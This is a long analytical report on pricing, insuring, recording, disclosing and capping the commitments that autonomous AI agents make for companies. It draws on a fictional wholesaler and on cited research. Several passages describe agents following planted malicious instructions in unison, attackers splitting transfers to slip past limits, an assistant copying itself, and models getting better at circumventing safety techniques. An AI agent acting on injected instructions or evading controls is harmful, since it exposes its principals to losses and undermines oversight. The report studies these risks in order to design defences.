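In the paper's worked example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then converts a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions score zero, the edit scores 0.081 and the conversion scores 0.621. R comes to 0.290 and p to 22.1%, so with $29,200 at stake the expected loss is $6,453. The insurer would charge $12,324, which is more than the expected loss mainly because the premium also includes 30% of the 95% expected shortfall.

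These amounts are sensitive to small choices. The example counts only the worst of the ten actions as the worst fifth, although a fifth of ten is two. Averaging the two worst actions would reduce p to about 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800.

The researchers tested the method on 25,000 simulated runs and 1,000 real runs by coding agents. In the simulation, a single price for everyone who used a product differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while a price based on each run's record differed by $569. This improvement is less impressive than it looks because the simulation generated the risk scores from the same hidden failure probability that determined the correct price, which guaranteed that the scores would be informative.

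The agents took real actions in the real runs, but the losses were still hypothetical. No insurer has a substantial history of claims for AI agents, so the researchers assigned dollar amounts by rule, using public incidents as a rough guide to scale. A second expert accepted 295 of 300 suggested labels unchanged, which supports the researchers' classification of the runs but not the dollar amounts.

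A harder test was to predict from the records which real coding tasks would fail. Given one failed run and one successful run, the method rated the failed one as riskier 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the sequence of tools used reached 67.6%. Run records therefore contain some information about risk, but much less than the simulated pricing results suggest. A failed coding task is also only a rough proxy for a financial loss.

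A premium only changes who pays for losses, so better pricing didn't reduce them. On the 1,000 real runs, intervening in the 18.8% where it seemed worth the cost reduced the 95% expected shortfall by 72%. That figure depends on an assumption about how much loss each intervention would prevent.

They also prove that an insurer can't diversify away a shared trigger by adding customers. Suppose a shared event has probability q and raises the average claim from μ₀ to μ₁. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)² rather than zero. For the wholesaler's orders, q is 4%, μ₀ is $0 and μ₁ is $50,000, which gives a standard deviation of about $9,800 per order. With 50 independent orders, it would be about $1,400 and would keep falling as the wholesaler added more.

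Even with good information about each run and the highest reported charge for extreme losses, the simulated insurer's premiums covered claims and running costs in only 79.8% of simulated portfolios. A formula in the style of the one *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes did so in only 4.5%, though a competitor ran that test.

Insurers may also be too optimistic about their customers. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), nearly half of surveyed underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

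Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes pricing each action before the agent takes it. The price is the risk of the action minus the risk of a safer alternative chosen in advance, such as drafting a payment instead of sending it. Under one version, the price depends only on total exposure before and after the action, so an agent can't make a $50,000 order look safer by splitting it into ten. This works only if the same total covers all ten orders, so an agent could still get around the rule by placing some of them through another company.

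Chen also warns that value-at-risk and expected shortfall can be inconsistent over time. Today's calculation may rank one plan as safer than another even though tomorrow's is certain to rank it as riskier. This is a problem for a company that recalculates its agents' exposure every day. Chen instead proposes a measure calculated backward from the end of the period, one step at a time. The companion paper *Insuring Every Action* (2026) applies prices based on such a measure while agents are running. Neither the prices nor the theorems behind them provide the missing data on how often agents cause losses.

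Run records are also of limited use for contingent commitments because a standing order that hasn't triggered has no run to examine. The wholesaler would have to estimate the order's risk from earlier purchases, which may be a poor guide to a price alert that has never occurred, or to agents whose vendor has since replaced the underlying model. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* recommends that insurers reassess the risk after a major model upgrade, and limits its method to agents with defined tasks and permissions. A purchasing agent with a fixed product list could qualify, but a general assistant with access to a user's email, passwords and payment card would not.

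## Who should be told about an agent's commitments, and what should they be told?

The fictional wholesaler can't calculate its maximum outlay or expected shortfall without a list of what its agents have committed it to. A commitment register is a running record of these commitments. No law or accounting standard requires one yet. Few outsiders should see the whole register. Managers need almost every detail, but a supplier only needs to know whether the order it received is valid.

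### What goes in the register

The entry for one of the wholesaler's 50 standing orders could look like this:

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A unique identifier, the vendor and model, and the employee responsible | Purchasing agent 17; head of purchasing |
| Principal | The legal entity that would have to pay | The wholesaler |
| Counterparty | Whoever could claim payment or performance | None yet; the supplier, once the agent orders |
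| Kind | Conditional obligation, credential or standing order | Standing order |
| Maximum amount | The most it can cost | $50,000 (1,250 cases at $40) |
| Trigger | The event that makes it fall due | The supplier's price falls to $40 |
| Expiry | When it lapses | 31 March |
| Means of revocation | Who can cancel it, how, and how long that takes | Head of purchasing, in the vendor's control panel, about five minutes |
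| Shared triggers | Other entries that depend on the same event | The same price alert as 49 other orders, $2.5 million in total |

The agent field works only if each agent has its own login. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that shared service accounts can weaken the audit trail. If all 50 purchasing agents used one account, the log would show that stock had been bought but not which agent bought it.

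Agents that copy themselves complicate this field further. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that creates 17 copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. Three months later, the FBI wants to know which AI used a defense contractor's network. The paper distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which tells agents apart as separate actors with their own goals. A commitment register mostly needs the thin kind, because the principal pays no matter which copy placed the order. Copies could share one entry if a single limit covers all of them.

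The register should list the maximum amount for each of the wholesaler's 30 access tokens as "no limit", along with the systems the token opens. It should contain only a reference to each token, because a thief who copied a register containing the tokens themselves could use them all.

A commitment should keep one entry number as it changes from a standing order to a purchase order to a debt. Otherwise the register would count the same $50,000 two or three times.

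Ordinary purchasing software already stores most of these fields for placed orders. It rarely stores shared triggers, which determine whether a problem affects one agent or all 50.

### Five audiences

The wholesaler could report to five groups, each with a different use for the information:

| Audience | What the wholesaler would report | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Every entry, with totals for each shared trigger | Continuously, with an alert when a total passes the board's tolerance |
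| Counterparties | Its legal name, the agent's authority for this deal, and whether that authority is still valid | At each deal |
| Insurers | Totals by kind, the largest shared trigger, controls and past losses | At application and renewal, and after major changes |
| Supervisors | Totals by trigger, with the vendor and model, in confidence | Quarterly if it is large enough, and soon after a serious incident |
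| Investors | Period-end, average and highest totals, and the largest shared trigger | With each set of accounts |

Little of this is compulsory today. Investors already receive whatever the accounting standards require, and an insurance contract may oblige the wholesaler to answer the insurer's questions.

### What managers need

The wholesaler's managers would get a warning on the first day. The 50 standing orders that share a price alert add up to ten times the board's $250,000 tolerance, although no agent has bought anything.

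The most relevant guidance for managers is COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026). COSO, a private body sponsored by five US accounting and finance associations, released it on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. The guidance builds on COSO's 2013 framework, the one companies most often use to evaluate their controls over financial reporting.

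COSO's guidance is available now, but it isn't law, and Deloitte advises against treating it as "a prescriptive rulebook". It may still have considerable influence, because US listed companies must assess their financial reporting controls every year, and auditors who already use the 2013 framework are likely to ask about the new guidance.

Several of its recommendations suit a commitment register. Each AI tool should have a named owner with the authority to change it, and the board should be able to see how the company uses AI. Companies should keep full audit trails of entries that an AI system posts unattended. In one example, an AI system posts accounting entries automatically only when its confidence exceeds a set threshold, and more than one person must approve any change to that threshold. The wholesaler could likewise require more than one person to approve raising an agent's maximum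 amount.

COSO also recommends an inventory of AI uses, with periodic scans for "shadow AI" that employees have adopted without approval. Its sample entry, for a tool that reads invoices, lists the tool's owner, objective, data sources, model, deployment and importance. None of these fields shows what the tool has committed the company to. KPMG recommends a central inventory that covers each agent's ownership, risk classification and policies. A company that followed both documents would know that it had 50 purchasing agents, but it might not know that all 50 were waiting for the same alert.

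### Is anything missing from the register?

An auditor who relies on the register has to check that nobody has altered its entries and that none are missing. Software makes the first check fairly easy. In a hash-linked log, each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later changes a $50,000 order to $5,000, the code calculated from that order no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An insider could recalculate all the later codes, so someone outside the company should regularly save a copy of the latest code.

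Missing entries are much harder to detect than altered ones. Blycha and colleagues point out in their discussion of audit that an unlogged action leaves no gap in the chain. If the wholesaler's agents made 430 price-match promises and logged only 400, the log would still pass every test for alteration.

Blycha and colleagues propose a checkpoint that every outgoing action has to pass through. They suggest building it into software such as NVIDIA's OpenShell, which confines an agent and sends all its connections through one supervising program. The checkpoint records each action before allowing it, and the agent has no other route to the outside world. Instead of searching for missing entries, an auditor can then check whether any other route exists and whether the checkpoint worked all year.

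The principle is sound and dates back to at least 1975 in computer security. OpenShell is available now, but the legal checkpoint that Blycha and colleagues would add to it is part of their proposed architecture, and they list empirical validation as an open question.

Even a perfect checkpoint on outgoing actions would miss the wholesaler's standing orders, because the agent sends nothing until the price falls. The wholesaler could fix this by making its purchasing system reject any order without a register number, so that any attempt to buy under an unregistered instruction would fail.

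Promises in chat need a different solution. The checkpoint would record an agent's message offering to match a price, but ordinary code can't reliably tell that the message is a promise. The wholesaler could require agents to make offers through a form that also creates a register entry. An auditor could then check a random sample of chats for promises made outside the form. If 300 chats contained none, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all chats contained one. With 20,000 chats a year, there could still be almost 200 unrecorded promises, worth up to about $20,000.

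Some agents never pass through the company's checkpoint. KPMG notes that employees across a company can create agents, which makes a complete inventory difficult, and suggests asking whether the company at least lists the tools that let them do so. An agent hosted by a vendor may also operate entirely from the vendor's systems. In such cases, auditors often rely on a SOC 1 report, an independent accountant's examination of the vendor's controls, but KPMG warns that a standard one may not address the risks specific to agents.

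Auditors can also look for missing entries by starting from evidence outside the register. COSO describes an accounting team whose AI system recorded expected expenses from past invoice patterns. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the system failed to record the monthly expense. The team found the omission when it investigated an unexpected difference in the month-end figures. Similarly, an auditor could ask the wholesaler's suppliers which orders they hold and compare their answers with the register. This works well for purchase orders but not for standing orders, which have no counterparty to ask.

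### What suppliers and customers can check

A supplier that receives an order from an agent needs to know which company will pay, whether the company authorized the order, and whether it has since withdrawn that authority. The supplier doesn't need to know the agent's price limit. Suppose the supplier was about to cut its price to $36 to clear old stock. If it learned that 50 agents would buy 62,500 cases at $40, it could stop at $40, and the wholesaler would pay $250,000 more. A rival that knew the limit could buy the stock first.

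This is a strong objection to publishing triggers but a weak one to identifying the principal. Google's payment protocol already lets a shop check an agent's authority without seeing the buyer's spending limit. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a more general version, in which an agent discloses only the parts of its identity that an audit or contract requires and proves with a cryptographic signature that the identity is its own.

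There is mostly no shared way to identify agents yet. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, found no US federal law on AI identity. It reports that Singapore's cybersecurity agency, in guidance from October 2025, told organizations to keep a registry of trusted agents. Blycha and colleagues found in November 2026 that no national digital identity framework in force covered agents, although a draft Vietnamese law would link software to its owner's identity.

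According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, US Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents. These agents would have to act in their users' interests, as fiduciaries do. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that Estonia has drafted a plan to give agents a code linked to a person in a shared register. The government has narrowed the plan so that at first only individuals could register, with one agent each. That would not help a company with 50 agents, and experts warn that the register could create security risks.

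China has gone furthest, with a state-run system described in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026). The system had been built when the paper was written and was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. It ties each agent to a verified person or company, its principal, without revealing the principal to the businesses the agent deals with. One government agency knows the principal's identity, and another knows which pseudonym belongs to which agent. Neither agency alone can trace an agent to its principal, so a legal authority has to obtain information from both.

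He and colleagues acknowledge that this separation depends on institutions rather than mathematics, so a state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. The person who registers an agent may also be a front for somebody else. Still, the system is a reasonable answer to the objection that disclosure exposes customers, at least where people trust the agencies. A shop paid in advance rarely needs to know the buyer's name, but a supplier that gives 30 days' credit needs it to judge whether the buyer can pay.

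Arbel and colleagues propose a more radical change, in which agents would run a new kind of company, the "A-corp", owned by identifiable humans. Agents could bind the company only by using its digital certificate, and actions without the certificate would have no legal effect. This would largely solve the auditor's problem, because an unrecorded promise in a chat would bind nobody. But it would shift the loss to customers who believed the promise, as the Air Canada passenger did, since many customers would never think to look for a certificate.

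Companies could also act without a new law. Blycha and colleagues argue that any company can refuse to deal with unregistered agents, just as a bank refuses customers it can't identify. But as long as few agents are registered, this would mean turning away business. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that companies can't solve the problem individually because, as agents start dealing with strangers on the open internet, the necessary controls come to depend on shared frameworks and public infrastructure.

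### Insurers may ask before the law does

Many business insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover AI losses by default. Insurers call this "silent AI". In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas cites a report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks comes from such policies.

Insurers have begun to change this. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for US general liability insurance, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One excludes injury and damage "arising out of" any machine-learning system that can create content such as text or code, which would include an agent built on a language model. Insurers worry that a single AI error can lead to thousands of identical claims.

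It isn't clear how many insurers use these exclusions. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, but that adoption might remain unknown until policies came up for renewal. By November, the exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and errors-and-omissions policies (which cover professional mistakes). Most clients hadn't checked their policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

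The standard exclusions matter less to the wholesaler than a broader one from the insurer Berkley. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries, damaged property and wrongs such as libel, so it wouldn't have paid for unwanted stock even without them. Insurance Journal describes Berkley's as an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors-and-omissions, fiduciary, and directors' and officers' policies. If shareholders sued the wholesaler's directors for failing to supervise its agents, a policy with this exclusion might not cover the claim.

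A company that wants to regain insurance cover for its agents has to persuade an insurer that it controls them, and a commitment register would be good evidence. Cyber insurance developed similarly. Insurers excluded hacking losses from ordinary policies, sold separate cover, and began asking applicants detailed questions about their security. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), one start-up, Harbor, has raised $10 million to go further by monitoring every agent a company runs, blocking bad actions, and insuring the remaining risk.

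An insurer would need to know about the wholesaler's $2.5 million shared trigger, the time it takes to cancel the orders, and any past losses, but not customers' names or price limits. The wholesaler should answer carefully, since an insurer may refuse a claim if the application misstated something important.

Exclusions can also discourage companies from keeping good records. If a policy covers an employee's mistake but not an agent's, a company could lose its claim because its log proves that the agent acted alone. An insurer that covers agents for an extra premium avoids this problem and still has a reason to ask for the register.

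The insurance industry hasn't settled on AI exclusions. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports a warning from John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". Anat Lior, a law professor whom Douglas interviewed, doubts that AI insurance will develop the way cyber insurance did, because companies use AI for almost everything. If Lior is right, insurers will put less pressure on companies to disclose what their agents do.

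### What only a supervisor can add up

Suppose 200 wholesalers use the same vendor's agents and the same price alert. Each wholesaler's register shows $2.5 million of standing orders, but together they could send suppliers $500 million of orders within minutes. No wholesaler can see this total, but a supervisor could if each company reported its totals by trigger, along with the vendor and model.

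Supervisors don't collect this information today, though some financial companies have related duties. Blycha and colleagues cite an Australian standard, in force since July 2025, that requires regulated institutions to manage their dependence on important service providers and plan how to leave them. Records kept under that standard would show which vendor a bank's agents depend on, but not what the agents have promised.

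Reporting triggers to a supervisor in confidence avoids most of the harm of publishing them, and the supervisor gets the details while they are still useful. But confidential reporting also creates a database that thieves and rivals would want to read. The supervisor could reduce this risk by collecting totals for each trigger without customers' names, and by replacing exact price limits with broad ranges.

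Small companies would find even this expensive, so a reporting rule would need a size threshold. One precedent is New York's RAISE Act, which applies to developers of the most advanced AI models with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). These developers must register by 1 January 2027 and report safety incidents within 72 hours, but the Act does not require them to register individual agents or their commitments.

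Revenue would be a poor threshold for companies that use agents, because a small company can run a thousand of them. The total a company's agents could spend would be a better threshold, and the company could estimate it by adding up the limits it has set. Either way, the fictional wholesaler, with less than $5 million at stake, would probably report nothing.

That would leave the 200 wholesalers and their $500 million outside the rule. The simplest remedy is to require the vendor to report, because it runs all the agents and may be able to see which instructions depend on the same alert. One report from the vendor would cost much less than 200 from its customers. But its report would miss agents that companies run on their own computers, and the vendor would have to collect sensitive information about its customers.

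Incident reports would serve a different purpose from quarterly totals. They could warn other companies that use the same agents. A report would come too late to stop the buying itself, because the agents could finish long before any 72-hour deadline.

### What investors need, and how much they can read

Investors need more than the total on the last day of the period. In the earlier example, a price alert on 10 February does not affect the commitments outstanding on 31 March. Suppose the wholesaler has a steady $1.8 million of other undelivered purchase orders, and receives and pays for the extra $2.5 million of stock on 2 March. Its closing total is $1.8 million, but its average for the quarter is about $2.36 million and its highest total is $4.3 million.

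A report that gave all three figures would show what the closing balance omits. Bank supervisors faced a similar problem when some banks reduced their short-term borrowing and lending against securities just before the end of a quarter. The Basel Committee therefore decided that banks should also disclose figures based on daily averages.

Totals like these would reveal little to the wholesaler's rivals, especially if it published them several weeks after the quarter ended. Large US investment managers, for example, have 45 days to publish their quarterly shareholdings. The delay would make the figures less useful as a warning, but supervisors and the wholesaler's managers would already have more recent ones.

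Another objection to disclosure is that companies will produce pages of warnings that nobody uses. Anthropic's prospectus, which says it is uncertain whether an agent can bind its user, is an extreme case. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) notes that the risk section takes up about 30% of the 240,000-word filing. Most people would need about five hours to read that section.

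The section contains substantive warnings, and Nolan (2026) picked out several striking ones in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* on the day the filing became public. For example, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Professional readers can evidently find important points in a long document, and journalists then pass them on.

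But the passage Nolan quotes on insurance gives no amount, so an investor can't compare it with another company's warning or tell whether the risk has grown. Companies also have little reason to shorten these sections, because adding a warning has almost no downside, while leaving one out may help a shareholder who later sues. US rules require a summary of no more than two pages when the risk factors exceed 15 pages. The summary saves readers time but doesn't give them figures.

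Chakravorti objects instead that the prospectus covers the harm AI could do to Anthropic's shareholders but not to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover the wider harm. Disclosing an agent's commitments only to shareholders has the same limitation on a smaller scale, since a note to shareholders doesn't help a customer with a disputed refund. The customer needs a copy of the promise and the name of the company that made it.

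A few figures would be more useful to investors than another warning. The warning "our agents may make purchases we did not intend" would be equally true before and after the wholesaler connected all 50 purchasing agents to one price alert, but the reported figure for the most they could spend in response to a single trigger would rise from $50,000 to $2.5 million.

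## How can an agent's exposure be capped in advance?

The fictional wholesaler's board tolerates $250,000 of exposure, but nothing yet stops its 50 purchasing agents from spending $2.5 million when the price alert arrives. A cap would prevent this by having software refuse any new commitment whose cost would push the running total in the commitment register over the limit. US stockbrokers and banks already work under limits of this kind.

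### When an order starts to count

The Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that send orders directly to a stock exchange. A broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and its systems must automatically reject any order that would exceed them.

Orders count toward the exposure limit as soon as the broker enters them, whether or not anyone has traded against them. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC explains that a fast trading system can build up a large exposure before anyone adds up its trades. The SEC therefore disagreed with a commenter who proposed counting only executed orders, which would have meant that a broker blocked new orders only after the limit had been passed.

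Some traders place many orders and expect only a few to execute. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount open orders for the likelihood of execution, provided they use a reasonable model and keep checking its accuracy. Such a discount is safe only if the orders don't share a trigger, so it would be dangerous for the wholesaler. Weighting its standing orders by their 2% monthly chance of triggering would reduce the counted exposure from $2.5 million to $50,000, well within the board's tolerance, but all 50 orders could still go ahead on the same morning.

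The SEC also considered brokers that apply limits separately at each exchange. If a customer's limit is $1 million and the broker gives it access to five exchanges, the broker can allow $200,000 at each. The broker can't raise the limit at one exchange even if the customer has used less at another. If the wholesaler's agents ran on five vendors' systems that didn't share data, it could likewise set a limit of $50,000 for each vendor. Some of the allowance would go unused, but the total could never exceed $250,000.

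### What a missing limit cost Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after its order router malfunctioned for 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) attributes the malfunction to old code in the router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using the code in 2003, and in 2005 it had moved the counter that the code used to detect when an order was complete.

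In July 2012, a technician installing new software on the router's eight servers missed one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. When 212 customer orders reached the missed server, the old code started up and kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

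Knight had limits, but none could stop an order. Some trading groups had position limits that did not count outstanding orders. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen showed trades only after execution, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

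At that morning's average pace, Knight's positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. A working limit would have let through orders already on their way, but it would have prevented nearly all of the loss. No software currently enforces the wholesaler's $250,000 tolerance by refusing orders once the agents reach it, just as none enforced Knight's $2 million limit.

### Limits on overdrafts within the day

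A bank makes payments from its Federal Reserve account throughout the day, and the balance can fall far below zero before other banks' payments restore it later that day. If the bank failed in the meantime, the Federal Reserve would bear the loss, so since 1985 it has limited these "daylight overdrafts" with net debit caps.

A bank's cap is its capital measure, a figure based on the size of its capital, multiplied by a number that depends on its category. Guidance from the Federal Reserve (2012) gives the multiples in force that year. For a bank with a capital measure of $100 million, they produced these caps:

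| Category | Multiple | Largest overdraft |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | $0 |
| Exempt from filing | 0.2, up to $10 million | $10 million |
| De minimis | 0.4 | $40 million |
| Average | 1.125 | $112.5 million |
| Above average | 1.875 | $187.5 million |
| High | 2.25 | $225 million |

The cap applies throughout the day, so a bank can't avoid it by repaying before the books close. It also rises and falls with the bank's ability to absorb a loss. Most limits on agents, such as $50,000 per purchase, aren't tied to the ability to absorb a loss.

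Unlike brokers' limits, net debit caps usually don't block payments. The Federal Reserve generally checks for breaches afterwards and blocks payments in real time only for some accounts (Federal Reserve, 2022). This can work because the Federal Reserve knows every bank, supervises many of them, and can cut a repeat offender's cap to zero. A supplier that receives an agent's order has none of these advantages.

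Fees also reduced overdrafts. In 1994 the Federal Reserve started charging for overdrafts above a certain size, and the total fell by about 40%. However, a review in 2000 found that a few healthy banks were delaying payments, and sometimes turning away business, to stay within their caps. The Federal Reserve responded by letting such banks borrow more if they pledged collateral.

In May 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed a stricter arrangement for firms that specialize in payments. They could open accounts that can't go below zero, and could use only payment services that automatically prevent overdrafts. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), this rules out the Federal Reserve's automated clearing house, which handles many payroll and bill payments. Several commenters had objected that excluding it would make the accounts much less useful. If one of the wholesaler's agents could buy through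 a channel that its cap didn't cover, the wholesaler would similarly have to choose between blocking a useful channel and leaving some of the agent's spending uncapped.

### A budget for losses that can't be recovered

A broker's limit is measured in dollars of shares, and a net debit cap in dollars of overdraft. An agent's actions are more varied. It may place an order it can cancel for free, buy stock it can resell, or sign a contract it can't escape. Counting all three at face value would let actions that carry little risk use up the cap.

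Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose an "irreversibility budget", which charges each action for the loss likely to remain after refunds, resale and cancellation. Because recovery is uncertain, the budget reserves an amount that the loss should exceed only 5% of the time, a form of value-at-risk. In their simulation this amount is 52% of the price, so $26,000 is reserved for a $50,000 purchase, although the average loss is $12,500.

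The ledger keeps separate budgets for the agent, the workflow it belongs to, and the company. Suppose the wholesaler gives each agent $30,000, the purchasing department $150,000 and the whole company $250,000. Five orders of $50,000, each counted as $26,000, bring the department's total to $130,000. A sixth would bring it to $156,000, so the ledger rejects it, even though it would fit within the agent's and the company's budgets.

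When an action passes at all three levels, the ledger reserves the amount at all of them in one step, so two agents can't both claim the last $26,000. Once the purchase is complete, the reservation becomes a charge against the budget for that period. If the agent cancels, the ledger releases the money.

The agent never sets the charge for its own action. The ledger takes the charge from a list that the company maintains, and charges any action it doesn't recognize at the highest rate that could apply. As long as the list is right, an agent misled by a malicious instruction can't get a final transfer charged as a refundable one.

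Used this way, the $250,000 budget limits losses, not cash payments. If it applied only at company level, nine of the wholesaler's 50 orders would go ahead, and the wholesaler would need $450,000 to pay for them. A company that might run short of cash also needs a limit on payments.

The ledger also has to reserve the amount of a purchase before the agent promises a supplier that it will buy. If the agent has told a supplier that it will take 500 cases below $40, refusing the purchase later could put the wholesaler in breach of contract. If nobody outside the company knows about a standing order, the ledger can wait to reserve the amount until the agent tries to buy.

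### Results of the simulation

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the budget in the simulation described earlier, using the wholesaler's figures of 50 agents, a $50,000 purchase limit and a $250,000 tolerance. They ran it 300 times, each time with a shared price alert.

With only the individual limits, losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs. They averaged 2.4 times the tolerance, as mentioned earlier, and 48 times the tolerance with 1,000 agents. With the shared budget, losses never exceeded the tolerance and averaged 0.48 times that amount, or about $120,000. The average stayed near that level however many agents there were.

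The budget held almost as a matter of arithmetic, because the ledger reserved 52 cents per dollar and the average loss was 25 cents, or about 48% of the reserve. The results on what the budget blocked and how it failed are more useful.

During the price alert, the budget allowed only 14% of the purchases the agents proposed. The company avoided a large loss if the alert was a mistake but missed most of the bargain if it was real, and the ledger doesn't show which was the case. All ordinary purchases before the alert went through, but afterwards the budget was empty and routine buying fell until the next period. Letting a supervisor approve a limited number of extra purchases restored 93% of that later buying and added $75,000 of exposure, which the ledger recorded separately as approved.

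A larger budget would also admit more purchases, but when the researchers doubled it to $500,000 and left the tolerance at $250,000, losses exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. Halving the original budget still let through 93% of routine purchases. A cautious company can therefore start with a low budget and still make most of its routine purchases.

Separate budgets for each workflow help protect the others when one overspends. In one test, a rogue workflow used up the company's shared budget, and another completed only 48% of its work. Limiting the rogue workflow to 60% of the total budget raised that to 89%.

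The researchers also simulated an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into many small ones. The individual limits let all of it through, while the shared budget stopped it at $459,000. At normal recovery rates, the resulting loss was within the company's tolerance, but if none of the stolen money were recovered, the loss would be nearly twice that tolerance.

### When the prices are wrong

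The budget failed most seriously when the price alert also made the goods harder to resell. When recovery fell from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, while the ledger still showed the company within its budget. At 25% recovery, a $50,000 purchase loses $37,500 on average, but the ledger reserves only $26,000. Nine such purchases would lose the wholesaler an average of $337,500 in total.

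Raising the charges once the alert has started doesn't help much. In the simulation, the alert lasted 50 time steps. When the ledger took five steps to detect it, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and a delay of ten steps was no better than never detecting it. Assuming a poor recovery rate from the start is safer for any purchases that share a trigger. If the wholesaler reserved $37,500 for each standing order, the budget would allow six of the 50 orders instead of nine.

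Setting prices too low in the price list is more dangerous than setting them too high. When the ledger charged half the correct amount, 32% of runs exceeded the tolerance with no warning. When it charged four times the correct amount, the agents could complete only 5% of their purchases by value, which staff would notice quickly. Labeling an attacker's final transfers as refundable was worse still, leading to excess losses in 77% of runs. Someone must therefore check the list regularly, and agents should not be able to edit it.

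Pricing actions by type is still worth the effort when the prices are right. On a mix of refundable and final actions, the budget allowed 1.8 times as much business by value as a cap on face value did.

The simulation assumes that agents react to the same event together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler checked this against the 38,452 recorded runs described earlier. They examined 35 planted instructions and found that an instruction led to the same action 84% of the time on average, with a low of 48%. A single agent typically took few outside actions, mostly near the end of its run. Each agent would therefore appear normal under an individual limit, even while the whole group was acting at once.

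These records support the assumption about behavior, but they don't include a test of the budget itself. They also contain no evidence on whether resale prices fall when many agents buy together, the effect that caused the 59% failure rate. A company would have to estimate that from its own market.

Checking takes very little time. A reservation across all three levels took 2.6 microseconds on one computer. A real system would be slower because it would have to save each entry permanently and coordinate between machines, but purchases rarely need to happen that fast.

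### Escrow and collateral

A company that hires someone else's agent can limit its loss by withholding the fee until the job is done. The Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua and colleagues propose for such jobs, treats the agent's fee separately from any money the agent needs to do the work. The fee goes into escrow, where a third party holds it until an evaluator confirms that the job is done. If the agent fails, the company gets the fee back.

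Escrow can't protect money that the agent must use before anyone can judge the result. In the standard's worked example, a user wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. An underwriter, acting as insurer, offers to cover the $10 for a 20-cent premium and asks the agent's provider to put up $1 as collateral. If the user pays and the provider agrees, the agent receives the $10. If the agent then loses the money in a way the policy covers, the underwriter compensates the user up to the policy's limit, and the provider can lose its $1.

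If either side refuses these terms, the user can cancel or sign an override accepting the whole risk. The override makes clear who will pay, but a hurried user may sign it as readily as people accept cookie notices.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 such jobs, with an average failure rate of 15%. When the premium equaled the expected cost of claims, the system reduced users' losses by 61%, but the underwriter ran out of money. When the premium was twice the expected cost, the underwriter stayed solvent, but fewer users bought cover and losses fell by only 24%. Collateral also prevented some failures, because some providers refused to post it and the riskier jobs didn't go ahead.

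The researchers chose the failure rates and the behavior of users and providers, so these percentages illustrate a trade-off and don't predict what a real market would do. Each simulated job also failed independently of the others, whereas the wholesaler's 50 orders share a trigger. An underwriter that covered all 50 would be liable for all of them at once if that trigger occurred, so it would need a cap of its own.

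For ordinary purchases, escrow protects the buyer if the supplier doesn't deliver. It doesn't help if an AI agent orders too much from a reliable supplier, because the goods arrive and the escrow holder releases the payment.

### A price for every action

*Insuring Every Action* adds a budget to the pricing method described earlier, which compares each action with a safer alternative. If the remaining reserve covers the price, the software sets that amount aside and issues a permission for that one action. If it doesn't, the software carries out the safer alternative, which for a large refund means drafting the refund and sending it to a person for approval.

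This is gentler than a flat refusal because the agent's work isn't wasted. It is also stricter in that the software doesn't return the reserved amount when an action turns out well, so a series of harmless actions can still use up the budget.

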